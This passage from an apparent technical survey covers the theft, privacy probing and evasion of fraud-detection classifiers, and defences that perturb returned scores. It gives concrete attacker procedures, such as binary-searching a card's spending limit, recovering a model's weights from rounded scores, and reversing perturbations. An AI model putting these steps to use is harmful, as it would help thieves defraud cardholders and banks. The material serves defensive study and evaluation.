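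The simple points model used earlier to explain gradients shows why this matters. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves afternoon purchases up to about €250. If every card had the same limit, a thief who started with a range of €0 to €640 could find that limit to within €10 in six queries, by halving the range each time. But if a card's history can add or subtract up to 0.2 points, the limit varies from €150 to €350 between cards. A thief who loses a card after a decline then has to continue the search on one with a different limit, and the earlier answers may no longer apply.

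The answers are also unreliable as training labels. A card may be declined because it has expired or the account is empty, and a shop that follows Stripe's advice will show the same message it shows for suspected fraud. Lunghi and colleagues add that automatic checks limit how often a thief can use each card, which slows the search and gives the bank time to retrain its detector.

A thief can still learn averages, such as how often one kind of purchase gets through. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes up to about 100 attempts. This is enough to compare a few kinds of purchase, but far too little to map a model with dozens of features. A thief may need no more than this, however. Lunghi and colleagues' FRAUD-RLA attack evaded a neural network without copying it, so a bank could not stop such an attack by making extraction impossible.

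Criminals who opened their own accounts would know the accounts' full history and could test payments without using up stolen cards, although repeated declines would probably attract attention. Those with leaked payment data could train a surrogate model on it, as the simulated thief did in the Milan experiments, and would not need to query the detector.

The risk is greater for companies that sell fraud or credit scores to other businesses, since a customer can submit many inputs and receive a score for each. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the financial sector particularly vulnerable and cite work that reconstructed risk-assessment models through such services. They also link extraction to a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, but this is weaker evidence because a criminal can imitate someone's voice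 without copying a bank's classifier.

Zhao and colleagues say that existing theory cannot establish how hard a model is to extract under different limits on the attacker. A company that sells a model's scores therefore has no formula for how many queries it can safely allow a customer. It can limit the number of queries or reduce how much each answer reveals.

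## Response perturbation against copying and privacy attacks

Suppose the invented bank also sells its fraud scores to online shops. A shop submits a payment, receives a score and decides whether to accept the order. One of the shops is collecting scores to build a copy of the model, but the bank doesn't know which one. The bank can alter the scores it sends to every shop, hoping to spoil the copy while keeping the scores useful to honest shops. It can still use the true scores for its own cardholders.

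### The defender's problem

A classifier with K classes returns a list of K probabilities, y. For fraud there are two classes and the list is (p, 1 − p), where p is the fraud score. In general terms, the defender replaces y with an altered list ỹ that solves

max_ỹ H(ỹ), subject to

- ỹ_k ≥ 0 for every class k, and Σ_k ỹ_k = 1,
- ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ε,
- argmax_k ỹ_k = argmax_k y_k.

H is the harm to the attacker. The altered list has to be a valid probability distribution, stay within a distance ε of the true one and, in most methods, keep the same top class. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so with two classes it is twice the change in p. If ε is 0.2, the bank can report a score of 0.71 as anything from 0.61 to 0.81. Keeping the top class leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. A bank would instead keep each score on the same side of its threshold.

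The difficulty is in choosing H, because the defender doesn't know what model the attacker is training or how.

### Rounding and withholding scores

The simplest methods remove detail without calculating H. Rounding to steps of size Δ returns Δ · round(p/Δ), and withholding returns only the decision.

Rounding scores may do little to prevent copying. The logistic regression that an attacker copied exactly from three scores had weights of 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.5. Rounded to one decimal place, the three scores become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, with log-odds of 0.41, 2.20 and −0.41. The same subtraction now gives weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and an intercept of 0.41. All three values are 10% to 20% closer to zero than the originals, so the boundary between the two decisions hardly moves. If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the copy and the original disagree on about 1.5% of inputs.

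Tramèr and colleagues also found that rounding real models' scores to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but the attack still did far better than one that used only the models' decisions. Rounding was more effective for some classification trees, where three or four decimal places severely undermined the attack. Several leaves can have the same score after rounding, so the attacker can't tell them apart. Rounding didn't hinder the attack on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class.

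### The reverse sigmoid

Instead of removing detail, a service can return detailed scores that are misleading. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula called the reverse sigmoid. It subtracts an S-shaped curve from each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two classes no rescaling is necessary, and the formula becomes

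p̃ = p − β[σ(γ ln(p/(1 − p))) − ½],

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, β sets the size of the change and γ its shape. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, a true score of 0.757 and a true score of 0.999 both come out as 0.700. The attacker can't tell from the answer alone which it was. Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so no decision changes at that threshold.

An attacker who takes these scores at face value gets a poor copy of the logistic regression.

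| Input | True score | Rounded | Reverse sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.6 | 0.597 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 0.9 | 0.802 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | 0.4 | 0.403 |
| Weights and intercept recovered | 2, −1, 0.5 | 1.79, −0.81, 0.41 | 1.00, −0.79, 0.39 |

The copy in the last column disagrees with the original on about 8.5% of inputs, nearly six times as many as with rounding.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that classify images or film reviews. They report that it lowered the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or made the attacker use up to 64 times as many queries, with little loss of the service's own accuracy. The figure of 64 comes from handwritten digits, where 300 images with true probabilities gave a copy that agreed with the original 97% of the time, and 19,200 images with class labels alone gave 96%. The method distorted the probabilities by 1.26 nats per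 query on one set of images and 3.27 on the digits, roughly equivalent to misstating a probability by a factor of 3.5 or 26.

Lee and colleagues designed their method to leave an attacker no better option than discarding the probabilities and training on the labels. They didn't intend to stop copying altogether, since the top class stays the same and an attacker can always use the labels.

### Prediction poisoning

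Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, wanted to do more than that. An attacker trains a surrogate by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that brings its answers closer to the ones the service gave. That direction is Gᵀy, where each row of G is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for one class. Orekondy and colleagues choose the altered answer to turn this direction as far as possible from the true one:

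H(ỹ) = ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖².

The service can't see the attacker's surrogate, so it calculates G from a stand-in of its own. A network with random, untrained weights worked best. For each query, the service then does the following:

1. It calculates the true answer y and the gradients G.
2. It tries each of the K extreme answers, which give one class a probability of 1, and keeps the one with the largest H. Call it y*.
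3. It returns the mixture ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the limit ε allows.

The main version drops the requirement to keep the top class, so it sometimes gives honest users a wrong answer. On handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of one attacker's copy from 87.3% to 35.7% and another's from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service lost less than 1% of its accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, the accuracy of the stronger attacker's copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the service lost about 2%. Random noise had to reduce the service's accuracy far more to lower the copy's accuracy by the same amount.

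All six of their datasets had at least ten classes, and the method has much less to work with when there are only two. Let F be the surrogate's fraud score on a payment and ∇z the gradient of its log-odds. The direction then simplifies to

Gᵀy = (p − F)∇z.

Changing p can lengthen, shorten or reverse this step, but can't change its direction in any other way. Suppose the true score is 0.71 and an untrained surrogate gives the payment 0.5. Training on the true score pushes the surrogate upwards. The bank could push it downwards only by reporting a score below 0.5, telling honest shops that a suspicious payment is probably genuine. A version of the defence that left every decision unchanged could slow this surrogate's training but not misdirect it.

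### False answers to unusual queries

Both of these methods alter the answers to everyone. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that attackers without suitable data send unusual queries, such as photographs of cats sent to a classifier of dog breeds. Their service has a detector for unusual inputs and a second model, f̂, trained to give wrong answers. It returns

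ỹ = (1 − α(x)) f(x) + α(x) f̂(x),

where α(x) is close to 0 for ordinary inputs and close to 1 for unusual ones. The attacker ends up with a training set full of wrong labels, while most honest users never meet the second model.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this defence reduced the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%. On a dataset of flowers, the copy was 14.3% accurate under this defence and 63.6% accurate under prediction poisoning, with the service itself about 91% accurate in both cases. The defence needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model, whereas prediction poisoning increases computation by several orders of magnitude.

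The method would be awkward to use with fraud scores. One sign of an unusual image is that the classifier gives no class a high probability. With two classes, that happens only when the score is near 0.5, so a bank that used this test would give false answers about the payments shops most need help with. Fraud is often unusual too, so a detector that looked at the payment itself could lead the bank to give false answers about real fraud. With only two possible answers, an attacker who works out that one is false also knows the true one, so the bank would have to make these answers random instead of reliably wrong.

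The shop in our example could avoid the detector by submitting its own customers' orders, which are the kind of input the model is meant to receive.

### MemGuard

Perturbation can also hide which records the bank trained on. *MemGuard* (2019), by Jia, Salem and colleagues, starts from the fact that many membership attacks are themselves classifiers, which take a list of probabilities and guess whether the record was in the training data. Small changes can fool a classifier, so MemGuard turns evasion against the attacker:

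1. The defender trains its own membership classifier, g, which gives the probability that a record was in the training set.
2. For each answer y, it looks for the smallest noise r that makes g(y + r) equal to 0.5, so that g can do no better than guess, while keeping the top class.
3. It returns y + r with probability min(1, ε/‖r‖₁) and the true y otherwise, which keeps the average distortion within ε.

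The defender makes the random choice once for each input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

In the earlier example of membership inference, the bank had trained on the fraud that scored 0.97, and the attacker identified it because its loss was below 0.10. If the bank reports 0.86 instead, the loss rises to 0.15 and the attacker concludes that the bank did not train on that record, but the bank still classifies the payment as fraudulent. Jia and colleagues report that MemGuard brought the attacks they tested close to random guessing without changing any decision.

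### Copying from decisions alone

These methods work only if the attacker needs the scores, and often the attacker doesn't. Orekondy and colleagues tested this by having the service return only the top class, which is the limit of rounding or withholding. With 50,000 queries, their strongest attack lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on a dataset with ten object classes. It lost more when there were many classes, up to 23.4 points on the bird dataset. When an attacker ignored the altered probabilities and trained on the labels, the reverse sigmoid and the version of prediction poisoning that keeps the top class lost most, and sometimes all, of their effect. The version that allows wrong answers still reduced the copy's accuracy by 9 points.

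Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced better copies. But Oliynyk and colleagues made close copies from labels alone, so a defence that preserves every decision would not have changed any answer they received.

An attacker who sees only a linear model's decisions can learn almost everything about it. The logistic regression's decisions reveal its boundary, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, but not the scale of its weights. They could equally be 4 and −2 with an intercept of 1, since doubling all three numbers moves every score further from 0.5 without changing any decision. An attacker who only wants to know which payments will pass doesn't need the scale. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a more general result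 of this kind for systems that predict costs and return only the plan with the lowest predicted cost. They give conditions under which the plans reveal a linear prediction model completely, apart from its scale.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent attacks that recover information about a network's weights from labels alone, by examining where the predicted label changes.

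Perturbation can slow copying. Against linear models, Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed 41 queries on average with scores and 827 with decisions alone. Suppose a lender buys credit decisions from the company that owns such a model, under a contract that allows 500 applications a month. The lender could copy the model on the first day if it received exact scores, but would need until the second month if it received only decisions. That delay might be useful to a company that retrains its model every few weeks, unless the lender opened several accounts.

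To do better, the company has to alter some decisions. Elmachtoub and colleagues suggest altering only those near a boundary, where attackers learn the most and a wrong decision does the least harm. The invented bank would decide at random when a score fell between, say, 0.48 and 0.52. They prove that the loss from the altered decisions grows at most in proportion to the width of this band, and that the attacker's error has a lower limit that never falls as the band widens. That limit covers attackers who treat every answer as correct, but one who knew about the defence could allow for errors near the boundary. In their tests on artificial problems and short-video recommendation, the defence increased the error of the attacks they tried, and the altered decisions caused a modest loss.

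Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) that membership inference works even when the attacker sees only the model's decisions. The attacker alters a record step by step and measures how much change it takes to flip the decision. Training tends to push records away from the decision boundary, so records that need a larger change are more likely to come from the training set. Suppose the bank's decision on one fraud switches to "approve" when the amount falls by €60, and on a similar fraud only when it falls by €180. The second fraud is more likely to be a training record. MemGuard preserves every decision, so it leaves both distances unchanged and does not weaken the attack. The attack takes many queries for each record, and the attacker has to be able to alter the features.

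Training the model to memorise less is a more dependable way to protect the people in the data. Differential privacy does this by adding noise during training, which limits the effect of any one record, but it does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a training method could ignore its data and set every weight to zero. The resulting model would reveal nothing about the people in the data, but anyone could still copy it.

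### Whether honest users can do without the scores

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that some applications need only coarse scores. A shop that sorts orders into "accept", "check" and "refuse", for example, could manage with one decimal place. But deceptive scores can disrupt this sorting. With the settings above, the reverse sigmoid never reports a score above 0.81, so a shop that refuses orders scoring over 0.9 would refuse none. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their method and others like it are unsuitable where users rely on the confidence of a prediction, as most buyers of fraud scores do.

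### Undoing the alteration

An attacker who does want the original scores can try to recover them, and random noise is the easiest perturbation to remove. If a service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every answer, the noise in the average of 100 answers to the same query has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The service can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, as MemGuard does, but the attacker can then average the answers to slightly different inputs.

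A fixed formula such as the reverse sigmoid is harder to undo because two true scores can produce the same altered one. Lee and colleagues note that, with K classes, one altered answer can have up to 2^K originals. They tried several attacks designed to counter their defence, including one that reversed the noise, and none did better than training on labels.

With a fraud score, though, each altered score has only two possible originals, since the second probability is always 1 minus the first. In the table above, the altered score of 0.802 could come from 0.924 or 0.972. With three altered scores, an attacker who knows the formula and its settings has eight candidate models. Two more queries identify the true model, because only it fits both the 0.743 returned at (0.5, 0) and the 0.500 returned at (0, 0.5). The attacker has then recovered the model exactly with five queries instead of three.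 If the attacker doesn't know β and γ, they are two more unknowns to solve for.

Attackers can also learn to reverse an alteration without working out the mathematics. They train their own models and apply the defence to them to collect pairs of true and altered answers. They then train another model to turn the altered answers back into true ones. Tang, Dai and colleagues, who propose a newer defence called ModelGuard, say that existing perturbation methods cannot effectively defend against the latest adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict, but they could test only the attacks they had thought of.

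Rounding can't be reversed from one answer, because the lost digits are gone. An attacker can get the information back by choosing queries that are further apart. Return to the logistic regression with scores rounded to one decimal place. The reported score jumps from 0.6 to 0.7 exactly when the true score passes 0.65, where the log-odds are 0.619. By keeping x₂ at 0 and repeatedly halving the range of x₁, the attacker finds this jump at x₁ = 0.0595. The jump from 0.8 to 0.9, where the log-odds are 1.735, is at x₁ = 0.6173. The first weight is therefore

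(1.735 − 0.619)/(0.6173 − 0.0595) = 2.00.

Each search takes about ten queries. With a third search along x₂, about thirty queries recover all three parameters to within 0.01, despite the rounding.

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, 2026), a course report by MIT students, tested the same idea on small neural networks. The initial attack recovers a network's weights by measuring how tiny changes to the input affect the output. Without rounding, it succeeded in eight of nine trials. Rounding the output to steps of about 0.0000000005, too small for any user to notice, stopped it every time.

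They then rewrote the attack to take much larger steps. To find the slope of the output at x in the direction d, it calculates

[lvl(x + Rd) − lvl(x − Rd)] · s/(2R),

where s is the size of a rounding step, lvl counts how many of these steps make up the output, and R is how far the attacker moves. Rounding can put this estimate out by at most s/(2R). With s = 0.01, moving by 0.001 allows an error of 5, which makes the estimate useless, while moving by 1 allows an error of only 0.005. The attacker increases R for as long as the output still changes in a straight line.

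On networks with one hidden layer, the new attack succeeded in all six trials when outputs were rounded to steps of about 0.000002, and in five of six when the steps were four times as large. It succeeded in one of six trials with steps of 0.00003 and in none with coarser steps, although it still worked at 0.008 in a preliminary test on a deeper network. Rounding a fraud score to two decimal places might therefore stop this particular attack on some networks, but it would not stop someone from training a surrogate on the rounded scores.

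Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, found the same pattern in image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their attack estimates the direction of each set of weights in one part of the network, and its estimates had an average alignment above 0.91 with the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Rounding and random noise both reduced alignment substantially when the attack kept its original step size, but adjusting the step brought it back to 0.92 under rounding and 0.91 under noise. The attacker needs the raw output of an internal part of the network, which a company selling fraud scores would have no reason to provide.

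Wu and colleagues concluded from the MIT results and the attacks on labels that limiting the precision of outputs does not generally stop attackers from recovering a network's weights. They also broke TraintoDefend, a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights so that attackers will mistake one for another. The existing attack recovered none of the protected layer in six networks, but it recovered the whole layer in all six after Wu and colleagues changed only its rule for sorting measurements.

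### Altered answers from language models

Companies that sell access to language models have the same problem, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on the text they return. One defence, antidistillation sampling, changes the model's choice of words so that a student model learns less from them. In Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, it cuts the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40% when the company accepts a 20% drop in its own model's accuracy. Those figures assume an attacker who sends each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Deleting the repetitive passages that the defence tends to produce made the student significantly more accurate, with no extra queries. Libon and colleagues argue that any claim about whether such a defence works must state how many queries the attacker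 can make, how many different questions they have, and what the service lets them control, such as the opening words of an answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks and ten defences under matched conditions and found that the same defence could work well against one attack and poorly against another. Some of these defences aim only to leave a hidden mark in the text, so that the company can later recognise a copy. Rewording the text can weaken the mark, but it can also make the copied model perform worse.

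## Response perturbation against query-guided evasion

A fraudster who can read a model's scores can use them for evasion without copying the model. Suppose the dishonest shop that buys scores from the invented bank wants to find a purchase that will pass on a stolen card. It can submit an order, change one detail and see whether the score falls. Altering the scores disrupts this search. The amount of disruption depends on how much the attacker changes the order between queries and on whether the attacker needs scores at all.

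### Estimating a slope from two queries

The attacker measures the score on either side of the current input and divides the difference by the distance between the two points:

slope ≈ [s(x + h) − s(x − h)] / (2h),

where s is the score, x is one feature and h is the step. In the simple points model, the night-time purchase of a €400 phone scores 0.71. If x is the amount in hundreds of euros, the slope there is about 0.041, so an extra €100 adds roughly 0.041 to the score. A thief could guess that a smaller amount looks safer, but the same calculation works for features whose effect is harder to guess.

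Now suppose the bank adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. The difference between two noisy scores has an error of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, which the attacker then divides by 2h. If the attacker repeats the pair of queries n times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the slope's error is

0.01 / (h√(2n)).

The table shows the effect with a single pair of queries.

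| Step either side | True difference between the scores | Standard deviation of the slope's error | Chance of getting the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 (h = 0.001) | 0.00008 | 7.1 | 50.2% |
| €10 (h = 0.1) | 0.008 | 0.071 | 72% |
| €100 (h = 1) | 0.082 | 0.0071 | Over 99.9% |

With the smallest step, the attacker does little better than chance. Averaging n repeats divides the error only by √n, so it would take 10,000 repeats with a ten-cent step to match one pair of queries with a €10 step. Wider steps reduce the error without extra queries, as they did against rounding.

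A wide step measures only the average slope over its range, which can mislead if the score rises and falls in between. This hardly matters in the points model, where even the €100 step gives almost exactly the true slope.

Random-search attacks such as Square Attack face the same problem, because noise misleads them whenever the true improvement is small by comparison.

### Noise that stays the same for each input

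When the noise is calculated from the input, the same payment always gets the same noise, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But the attacker can still average over payments of slightly different amounts, as when copying a model. A hundred orders at one-cent intervals around €300 each get different noise, so averaging their scores reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.001. The true score changes by only about 0.0004 over that range, so the different amounts add little error.

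Giving neighbouring payments the same noise would stop this averaging, but it would also let the attacker find the exact difference between their true scores by subtracting one noisy score from the other, because the shared noise cancels out.

### Output randomisation, 2019 to 2021

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added random noise to the probabilities that image classifiers returned. They report that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was enough to stop the ZOO attack, which estimates the slope for one pixel at a time. At 0.01, the classifiers were still as accurate as before.

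Other attacks were harder to stop. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) used 100 ImageNet photographs to test two that change many pixels at once. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Attack | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited attack | 100% | 73% | 2% | 1% |
| Bandit attack | 92% | 58% | 7% | 6% |

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) found a stronger effect with noise of 0.01. The attackers aimed for one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. Noise reduced their success rates from 95–100% to 10–15% on handwritten digits, and from 76–100% to at most 2% on ImageNet. Random guessing among the ten digits would already succeed about 10% of the time. Accuracy hardly fell with noise up to 0.02. In these tests, Aithal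 and Li also restored the original top class whenever the noise displaced it.

They calculated that noise of 0.01 would multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by between 5,000 and 90 billion, depending on the classifier. Those figures come from a simplified model of the search with assumed values for several constants, so the measured success rates are better evidence.

Aithal and Li also report that rounding probabilities to as few as four levels did not reduce the attacks' success. This is hard to explain, because two nearly identical images would usually get the same rounded score, so the attacker could not tell from the scores which way to change the image.

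### Why the papers disagree about averaging

Khan and colleagues let ZOO average 10, 50 or 100 answers to each query and found that it still failed. Park and colleagues got the same result with ZOO's usual optimiser, Adam. When they switched to Newton's method, averaging let the attack succeed on two datasets, even with noise of 1. They suspect that Adam failed because it made smaller changes to the image.

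Aithal and Li found that, with noise of 0.01, averaging 1,000 answers modestly raised one attack's success rate, from 20% to 30% on the small colour images of CIFAR-10 and from 15% to 23% on digits. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested Square Attack against noise added to a network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities. Averaging only ten answers raised the attack's success rate from 56.5% to 69.9%.

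Much of the disagreement probably comes from step size. ZOO used a step of 0.0001, so noise of 0.01 gives each slope estimate an error of about 71. Averaging 100 answers to each query reduces the error to about 7, which is still far too large. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels at once, so the scores it compares differ by more and it needs fewer repeated queries.

The effect of noise also depends on the size of the probability that the attacker is trying to raise. In Aithal and Li's classifiers, classes other than the top one had average probabilities of 0.001 or less, so noise of 0.01 was at least ten times larger than the values the attacker was trying to measure. But a payment with a fraud score of 0.71 has a 0.29 probability of being genuine, which the same noise barely changes.

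Another reason, according to Khan and colleagues, is that these attacks use the logarithm of each probability. Noise with standard deviation σ lowers the average logarithm of a probability p by about σ²/(2p²), and averaging more logarithms does not reduce this bias. But the attacker can remove most of it by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The bias is also small, at about 0.0006 for a probability of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

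Park and colleagues found that wider steps slightly improved ZOO's success against a noisy classifier but greatly reduced it against an undefended one. Aithal and Li likewise argue that wide steps make the slope estimates less accurate. Their argument is more convincing for images, where thousands of pixels interact and the total change has to stay small, than for a payment whose amount a thief can change by €100.

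### Scores that point the wrong way

Attackers can average out noise, so some defences mislead them systematically instead. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA. In its simplest version, within each of a series of short ranges, the score appears to get worse as the attacker's input gets better. An attacker who knows this can search in the opposite direction. A later version mixes stretches where the score rises with stretches where it falls, to stop both searches.

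Dashtbani and colleagues got past the later version with an attack that changes direction after a set number of steps without progress. The success rate rose from 46% to 81%, although the average number of queries per successful attack also rose, from 115 to 2,946. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, developed much the same attack. They then proposed a defence that switches between correct and reversed slopes over very narrow ranges, so that neither direction is reliable.

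On one ImageNet classifier, the defence kept accuracy at 61% under the most damaging of four versions of Square Attack, while the standard version cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 2%. The version that did the most damage against the defence sometimes accepted changes that seemed to weaken the attack, to escape false dead ends. This version was generally weak, leaving even the undefended classifier 58% accurate, and a better one might do more damage to the defended classifier.

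Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence multiplies the raw outputs by a random number, such as one between 0.5 and 10. This changes the confidence but never the top class. With a fraud score, it would mean multiplying the log-odds, so the phone that scores 0.71 could be returned as anything from 0.61 to 0.9999. Averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate against this defence from 40% to 55%.

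### Gradient confusion

A newer defence takes the idea of misleading scores further. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, calculate for each input which false scores would mislead a search most. An attacker usually tries to reduce the margin f, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The true gradient ∇f shows how each feature affects that margin. The defence looks for altered probabilities ỹ, with an apparent margin f̃, that solve

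min_ỹ ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ.

The inner product ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ is lowest when the apparent gradient points away from the true one. An exact solution is impractical, because the gradient depends on the altered probabilities that the defence is trying to find. The service therefore uses an approximation:

1. It calculates the true probabilities y, and how each class's raw output responds to every feature of the input.
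2. It uses these to work out the most misleading gradient.
3. It searches for probabilities that imply a gradient as close to this as possible, within the limit ξ, which was 0.5 in the experiments.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the top class has changed, it restores the original one.

The same input always gets the same answer, so repeating a query tells the attacker nothing new.

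If the true and apparent gradients are θ degrees apart, an attacker who tries a tiny random change misjudges whether it helps with probability θ/180. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles from 24.5° to 84.4° on ten ImageNet photographs, which would mean misjudging between 14% and 47% of such changes. All the averages are below 90°, so the apparent gradient still points partly in the right direction. On this evidence, the defence slows a search but does not usually send it in the wrong direction.

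Tests of the defence used 1,000 images per dataset and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. A total limit caps the combined size of an attack's changes to an image, and a pixel limit caps the change to each pixel.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on raw outputs | Random scaling | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, total limit | 82.7% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
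| Bandit, pixel limit | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square, total limit | 87.8% | 21.0% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square, pixel limit | 99.4% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, pixel limit | 99.0% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLe, few pixels changed | 79.8% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion did best against five of the six attacks and did not reduce accuracy. Its advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, gradient confusion cut the success rate of Square Attack with a pixel limit from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it to 26.7%.

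Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging ten answers succeeded 24.0% of the time, and changing direction after ten failed steps succeeded 30.1% of the time. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, so they are weak tests of what a well-informed attacker could do. Averaging identical answers only uses up queries. Against other defences, the direction-changing attack succeeded 40.5% of the time on AAA, and averaging succeeded 36.2% of the time on random scaling. Gradient confusion's worst result, 33.8%, is lower than either, but only slightly lower than random scaling's. Javeri and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a model to reverse the alterations, as attackers have done against defences meant to prevent copying.

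The defence makes each prediction take about 15% longer and distorts the answers more than the other methods do. On ImageNet, the average distance between the true and altered probabilities was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for noise on raw outputs. This exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the rescaling comes after the search.

All these tests used images with at least ten classes. A fraud score has only two. If their probabilities always add up to 1, the solution to the method's equations is to move the score as far from 0.5 as the limit allows. With ξ = 0.5, the score can move by 0.25. The phone's score of 0.71 becomes 0.96, and if a lower price reduces the true score to 0.64, the bank reports 0.89. The attacker still sees the full improvement of 0.07.

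True scores above 0.75 would all come back as 1.00. This would hide small improvements to very suspicious payments, but it would also stop an honest shop from telling a doubtful order from near-certain fraud.

### Attacks that don't use scores

Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both say that their defences do not protect against attacks that use only the classifier's decisions, because the defences leave every decision unchanged. The same applies to gradient confusion. Such a defence can still increase the number of queries an attacker needs. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, the strongest score-based attacks on images need only dozens of queries, while decision-only attacks need thousands.

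The difference can be much smaller for payments, which have fewer features to search. If every card had the same spending limit, an attacker could find it to within €10 from six approvals or declines. FRAUD-RLA learned only from approvals and declines, so adding noise to the score would not have changed its feedback.

A bank could also let the noise change some decisions, but this would harm some honest customers and might not stop the attacks. When Aithal and Li allowed noise of 0.01 to change the top class on CIFAR-10, the success rate of one decision-only attack, Sign-OPT, fell from 100% to zero, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded 88% of the time, using about a million queries per image.

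An attacker who transfers adversarial examples from a surrogate also avoids the altered scores, because they search on their own model. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that output randomisation does not address such transfer attacks. Perturbation may make a surrogate trained on the target's scores less accurate, but it has no effect on one trained on leaked payments.

Attackers can also use a surrogate to suggest changes and the target's scores to refine them. With noise of 0.01 in Aithal and Li's ImageNet tests, such an attack still succeeded 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the classifier, while ZOO never succeeded.

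### Who can read a fraud score

Thieves at an ordinary checkout see only "approved" or "declined", so perturbing the score gives the bank no extra protection against them. It could matter when someone can see the score, such as a shop that buys scores or a criminal who has broken into a shop's systems.

Noise of 0.01 would do little to stop such an attacker, who can compare a €300 order with a €500 one and almost always see which scores lower. The bank would need noise of about 0.1 to reduce the chance of a correct comparison to 72%. A shop that refuses orders scoring above 0.5 would then accept about 16% of orders with a true score of 0.6. If the bank added fresh noise to each response, the attacker could repeat the pair of queries ten times and raise the chance of a correct comparison to about 97%.

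Returning only "accept", "check" or "refuse" would be simpler and would give honest shops consistent answers. The attacker would still learn when an order changed category, but would not see smaller improvements.

Email senders do not need the filter's scores. Proofpoint's customers could remove the scores from email headers, which would hide them from senders without making them less accurate for the filter.

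## Observed attacks and the cost of the two defences

Nearly every attack described so far was an experiment. Even the people who copied Proofpoint's mail filter were security researchers. Criminals' attacks on working classifiers are harder to find out about, because companies seldom publish their losses and an attack that nobody notices leaves no record.

### The search for adversarial examples in use

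The best-known attempt to find real attacks is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta or at security companies. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures and harms involving AI. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held at the time, two matched the keyword "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

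These counts are weak evidence of how often attacks happen. An incident enters the database only if someone notices it and describes it publicly, and a journalist writing about a fooled detector might use neither phrase. By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But the database covers every kind of harm from AI, so its growth does not mean that evasion has become more common.

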